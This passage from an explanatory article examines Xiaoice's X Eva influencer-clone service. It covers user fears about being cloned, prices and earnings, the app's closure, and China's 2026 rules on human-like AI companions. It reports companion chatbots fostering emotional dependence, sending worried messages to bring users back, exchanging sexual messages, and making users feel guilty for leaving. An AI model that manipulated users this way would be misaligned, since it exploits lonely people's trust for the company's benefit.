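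Close relatives are probably the hardest people to convince. In 2024 a Chinese singer used Xiaoice's cloning technology to recreate his late daughter, and the study reports that this gave the family considerable comfort. But a Xiaoice founder told the researchers that the eyes were the hardest part, and that however good the technology was, relatives could always see at a glance that something was off. The founder was conceding a problem with appearance, which a video captures far better than character.

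### Being copied, and being told

People may have reasons to dislike both good and bad copies of themselves. Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon studied this at the University of British Columbia, whose page *AI cloning* (2023) introduces their work. They showed 20 people eight imaginary scenarios involving AI clones, as Yoon explains in *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. Participants feared that a clone might be misused or take their place, and that being copied would make them feel less unique. They also worried that a friend or relative might grow too attached to the clone, or misremember the person because of something it did. Because the participants had not been cloned themselves, the study shows what people fear, not how common these harms are.

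The last of these fears also concerns the audience. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab told Kwek, in *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*, that clones can take on the identity of someone people already know and trust, and so influence how those people think and make decisions. It therefore matters whether people know when they are watching a clone.

In September 2023 an AI clone of Chen Yiru, an actor and singer also known as Calvin Chen, ate chicken feet on a livestream for 15 hours, according to China Film Insider. The clone was not from X Eva. The stream carried an AI label, and Chen lost 7,000 followers in three days. That was less than one in a thousand of his 9 million followers, and a large account can lose some in any week. Sixth Tone ran a screenshot of one of his livestreams with a story about a streamer's use of stock footage, so the video may have been recycled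 recordings rather than AI. Sixth Tone also reported that Chinese guidelines treat product promotion in livestreams as endorsement and require artists to have used a product sufficiently before they recommend it. An avatar can't taste food, so viewers would have to trust that the actor had tried it.

X Eva's users, by contrast, had opened an app for talking to clones, so they knew that the influencer wasn't typing. But an "AI" label doesn't show fans which parts of a conversation came from the influencer and which the model invented. A company that advertises a clone as having the influencer's memories also encourages fans to believe every story the clone tells.

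## What the clones sold and what they earned

In 2023, many Chinese AI companies sold other businesses access to their language models and charged them for each use. Li Di thought this was a poor business. In January 2024 he told TMTPost that large models were expensive to run but not scarce, that more than 100 of them would soon be hard to tell apart, and that Xiaoice would not join the others in cutting prices. The price war he predicted followed that May, when Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its own free.

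Li preferred to sell finished products, such as the clones. A business that needs text summarised can easily switch to a cheaper model, but a fan who is attached to one influencer's clone can't get the same thing from a rival. This is the commercial side of his view that a lasting emotional bond is worth more than a useful tool, and it helps explain why he expected avatars of individual people to become a major consumer business. Attachment gives fans a reason to stay, but it doesn't show how many would pay or whether their money would cover the computing, which Li expected to remain expensive for a long time.

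### Prices and earnings

Basic chat was apparently free, and Jing Daily Culture lists two paid levels above it. A year's subscription cost twelve times the monthly price.

| Level | Monthly price | What it added | Yearly sales from 10,000 subscribers | Subscribers needed for 100,000 yuan a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Emotional mode" | 6 yuan ($0.84) | Voice messages, the clone's social feed | 720,000 yuan | about 16,700 |
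| "Super mode" | 30 yuan ($4.19) | Video calls, office help, copywriting | 3.6 million yuan | about 3,300 |

Jing Daily Culture only assumed that Hu Wenjie's clone, which had 300,000 conversations, had 10,000 subscribers. If each user started five conversations, the clone had 60,000 users, and one in six would have had to subscribe, which is a high share for an app with a free version.

The yearly sums are also total sales, before anyone takes a share. Most of the revenue was to go to the person cloned and a small percentage to Xiaoice, which did not publish the exact split. App stores also take a commission, and Apple's standard rate in 2023 was 30%. If Apple took that from a 6-yuan monthly subscription and the person cloned got 80% of the rest, that person would receive 3.36 yuan. Xiaoice would receive 0.84 yuan to cover a month of computing, staff and safety checks. The fee was flat, so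 fans who talked to a clone more would have cost Xiaoice more without bringing in more revenue.

CarynAI, the American clone released a few weeks earlier, charged $1 a minute, so its income rose with use. A month of Xiaoice's video calls cost about as much as four minutes with CarynAI. According to Global Times, which cites The Washington Post, CarynAI made more than $100,000 in its first week. Caryn Marjorie projected from that early demand that she would earn $5 million a month.

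In January 2024 TMTPost reported that some top influencers were making over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month and a million yuan a year from their clones. The yearly figure was probably a forecast, because the clones had existed for only seven months and the same article says elsewhere that top creators were "expected" to pass a million. The monthly figure is believable for a few people. An influencer with a million followers would need one in 300 of them to buy the 30-yuan subscription, or a somewhat larger share if the 100,000 yuan was what remained after deductions. Some of the money may also have come from elsewhere, since the clones were on Taobao by then.

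Very few of the claimed 800,000 creators can have earned anything close to this. A creator who persuaded 20 friends to pay 6 yuan each a month would bring in 120 yuan before deductions. Jing Daily Culture expected that ordinary people would mostly share their clones for free.

The figures for the number of creators, their earnings and the revenue split all came from Xiaoice, with no outside check. The prices are more reliable because any user could see them in the app, and Global Times also reported a charge of under a dollar.

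### What the market thought

On Monday 5 June 2023, four days after the first clones appeared and before there were any earnings to judge, shares in companies linked to AI cloning jumped on the mainland Chinese exchanges. Liao reported that Beijing Quanshi World Online rose by its 10% daily limit to 33.29 yuan, and Guangzhou Frontop Digital Creative by its 20% limit to 46.48 yuan. Jing Daily Culture also names two of Xiaoice's business partners among the gainers, the livestreaming company Yaowang and the animation company Alpha. Xiaoice had no listed shares, so the gains reflected enthusiasm for AI cloning and were little evidence about the company.

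An unnamed technology executive in Beijing told Global Times that the market could be very large because Chinese fans already spend heavily on their idols. Wang Chao, founder of the Wenyuan Institute for Politics and Economics, a Beijing think tank, doubted that clones could make money as companions for long. He argued that people find it hard to detach themselves from the physical world, so the product might be popular only for a while.

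X Eva did well for a time. Feng's *China's AI giants cosy up to virtual companions* (2024), in the South China Morning Post, called Xiaoice the market leader and X Eva the most popular virtual companion service in China, without saying how popularity was measured. Rivals were arriving quickly. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, released a companion app called Maoxiang in March, and by May it was third in the country by downloads. Baidu and Tencent also had companion apps.

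Popular companion apps can earn very little. Character.AI, the best-known American one, made $16.7 million a year as of April 2024, or $0.72 per user, according to 乌塔 (2026), in *被大厂叫停的AI社交，吸干了日本人的钱包*. (The article gives Character.AI 233 million monthly users, but the $0.72 average implies 23.3 million.) That did not cover even staff costs, and 乌塔 cites this as a main reason why big Chinese companies cut spending on such apps in 2025. Users in Japan, Xiaoice's other launch market, have been more willing to pay. A character-chat app called キャラぷ took more than $7 million there in about a year from fewer than 830,000 downloads.

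Xiaoice closed X Eva in November 2025, citing a "change of business strategy", which is consistent with weak earnings but doesn't prove them. Mergeek still carried the app's description in 2026, but such listings often stay up after a product closes. It is unclear what happened to the clones on Taobao. Wang's prediction held at least for X Eva, although the fight over control of Xiaoice and competition from larger rivals may have contributed to the closure as much as fans losing interest.

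Other companies kept trying. In July 2026, TMTPost's Chinese site, 钛媒体, described the trade as real demand and a fake business in *三万条聊天记录，养不活一个AI智能体*. The same site reported in *跟AI谈恋爱，年轻人图什么？* that by November, companion apps were selling monthly passes for a little over ten yuan and "memory packs" for tens of yuan more.

### "No one will be alone"

In its description of X Eva, Xiaoice promised a deep emotional bond between clones and humans, and a future world in which "no one will be alone anymore". According to Jing Daily Culture, the company promoted "virtual girlfriends (or boyfriends)" as the main attraction.

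The company cited late-night use as evidence that people needed the clones. A Xiaoice engineer said on the state television channel CCTV 9 that use rose substantially after midnight, when people want intimate conversation but hesitate to ring anyone. Li Di had made the same argument about the older Xiaoice chatbot in 2021, when he told Chen that use peaked between 11 pm and 1 am and that talking to it was "always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling". Late-night use suggests that some people want company, but people do many things on their phones at midnight, and the timing doesn't show whether they felt less lonely a month later.

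In Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* (2020), a young man credits a message from the older Xiaoice chatbot with stopping him from killing himself. Li told the same reporter that AI partners were meant as a "rebound", to support people still looking for a human partner, but many users told Sixth Tone that they wanted no one else. Li's argument is a decent defence of the product, but it conflicts with his commercial case, because the company would lose users who found a partner and keep those who formed the long-term bond he described to TMTPost.

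Danit Gal, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, told Chen that users "trick" themselves into thinking a system without feelings returns theirs. Li acknowledged that users commonly suspected there was a real person behind the chatbot, and one student took months to accept that there wasn't. A clone makes this mistake easier because the influencer it copies is real and has feelings. The influencer probably doesn't know the fan, but an affectionate voice message from the clone can sound like affection from the influencer.

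The company can also take the companion away. When Xiaoice made its chatbot more cautious, a user asked Sixth Tone to tell Li, "You made money from us. Please don't take her away."

Fans also tell a companion things that they tell nobody else. Li said that Xiaoice stored conversations separately from personal details and that nobody inside or outside the company could read the records of its emotional screening. Those protections address leaks and prying employees, but not the concern of Chen Jing of Nanjing University, who worried about what the company itself would do with the data. She argued that lonely people were giving Xiaoice a great deal of power over them and that it could use their conversations in its other businesses. By 2020 technology developed through the chatbot had helped bring in more than 100 million yuan from corporate contracts. Nearly 1.4 million people would have to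 pay 6 yuan a month for a year to match that.

The Beijing executive told Global Times that companies could easily slide into vulgarity, because sex and romance make money faster. Xiaoice's older chatbot had already exchanged sexual messages with adult users, and the social apps QQ and WeChat had each removed it for a time after scandals over its content. Li's team then built what he called "an enormous filter system", which made the chatbot duller and upset its fans. Sexual conversations were a more serious risk with clones, because they would be in the voice of a real person who had agreed to be copied but might not have agreed to that use.

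### The 2026 rules

Five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on "human-like interactive services" on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. Article 2, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), covers AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. X Eva, which sold an "emotional mode", closed before the measures existed, but they would clearly have covered it.

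Article 8 forbids companies to flatter users excessively or to induce emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment.

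钟 (2026) writes in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* that the app must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, that users can copy and delete their conversations, and that companies need separate consent before they train models on the sensitive parts.

The rules bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. X Eva's store rating allowed users from about 17, a year below the age of adulthood in China, so its virtual girlfriends and boyfriends would have needed a higher age limit and a real age check. Some companion apps now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact.

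It is harder to say whether Li's long-term bond would be legal. The rules allow companionship and even encourage it for the elderly, so attachment alone can't be the offence. Much would depend on design. When a teenager went quiet, the older chatbot once wrote that it was "very worried" and asked him to message. A company that sends such messages because they bring users back is close to what Article 8 forbids, even though a friend might write the same thing. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to leave.

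X Eva's slogan would also be risky today. Zhang Li, a law professor, told Legal Daily (法治日报) in a discussion of companion robots that advertisements should not promise to "cure loneliness", because nobody can prove that claim.

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen switched off user-made AI characters on the day the rules began, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. He added that private one-to-one chats are hard to supervise. Doubao gave users until 15 October to read and save their old conversations, but according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* (2026), neither Doubao nor Qianwen let them move a character to another service.

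### Li Di's view in 2026

Li, whose company had sold virtual boyfriends, no longer believes in companionship as a product of its own. In September 2026 he told 凤凰网 that AI socialising is a "false proposition" (伪命题) and that emotional company was never a separate line of work. He said that using emotional intelligence to build a virtual boyfriend who only chats is thinking too small, because the same ability should go into everything an AI does.

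Li now says the figure to watch is revenue relative to spending on graphics processors. He calls daily users and annual recurring revenue "worthless" as measures because they leave out the cost of computing. He also wants to charge different prices for different intellectual results. A flat 6 yuan for unlimited conversation does badly by his measure. If an hour of voice conversation cost 0.2 yuan to compute (an invented figure), a fan who talked for an hour every night would use up the whole subscription, leaving nothing for the influencer or the app store. Xiaoice announced how many creators it had and what the best-paid ones earned, but it never published what the clones cost to run, so outsiders can't apply Li's test.

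In December 2026 Li told 孟 and 吴 (2026), in *明日新程（Nextie）创始人、“小冰之父”李笛*, that the ability to charge more always comes from attachment and from being irreplaceable, and that newer, cheaper tools will replace any mere tool. He made almost the same argument for the clones, but he has dropped the idea that attachment alone is enough to sell. His new company's agents are supposed to help people think through hard decisions, and they can lose their tempers, disagree with users and refuse requests. They will also keep "emotional memory" of the people they work with, so he may still have to show regulators whether Article 2 covers them.
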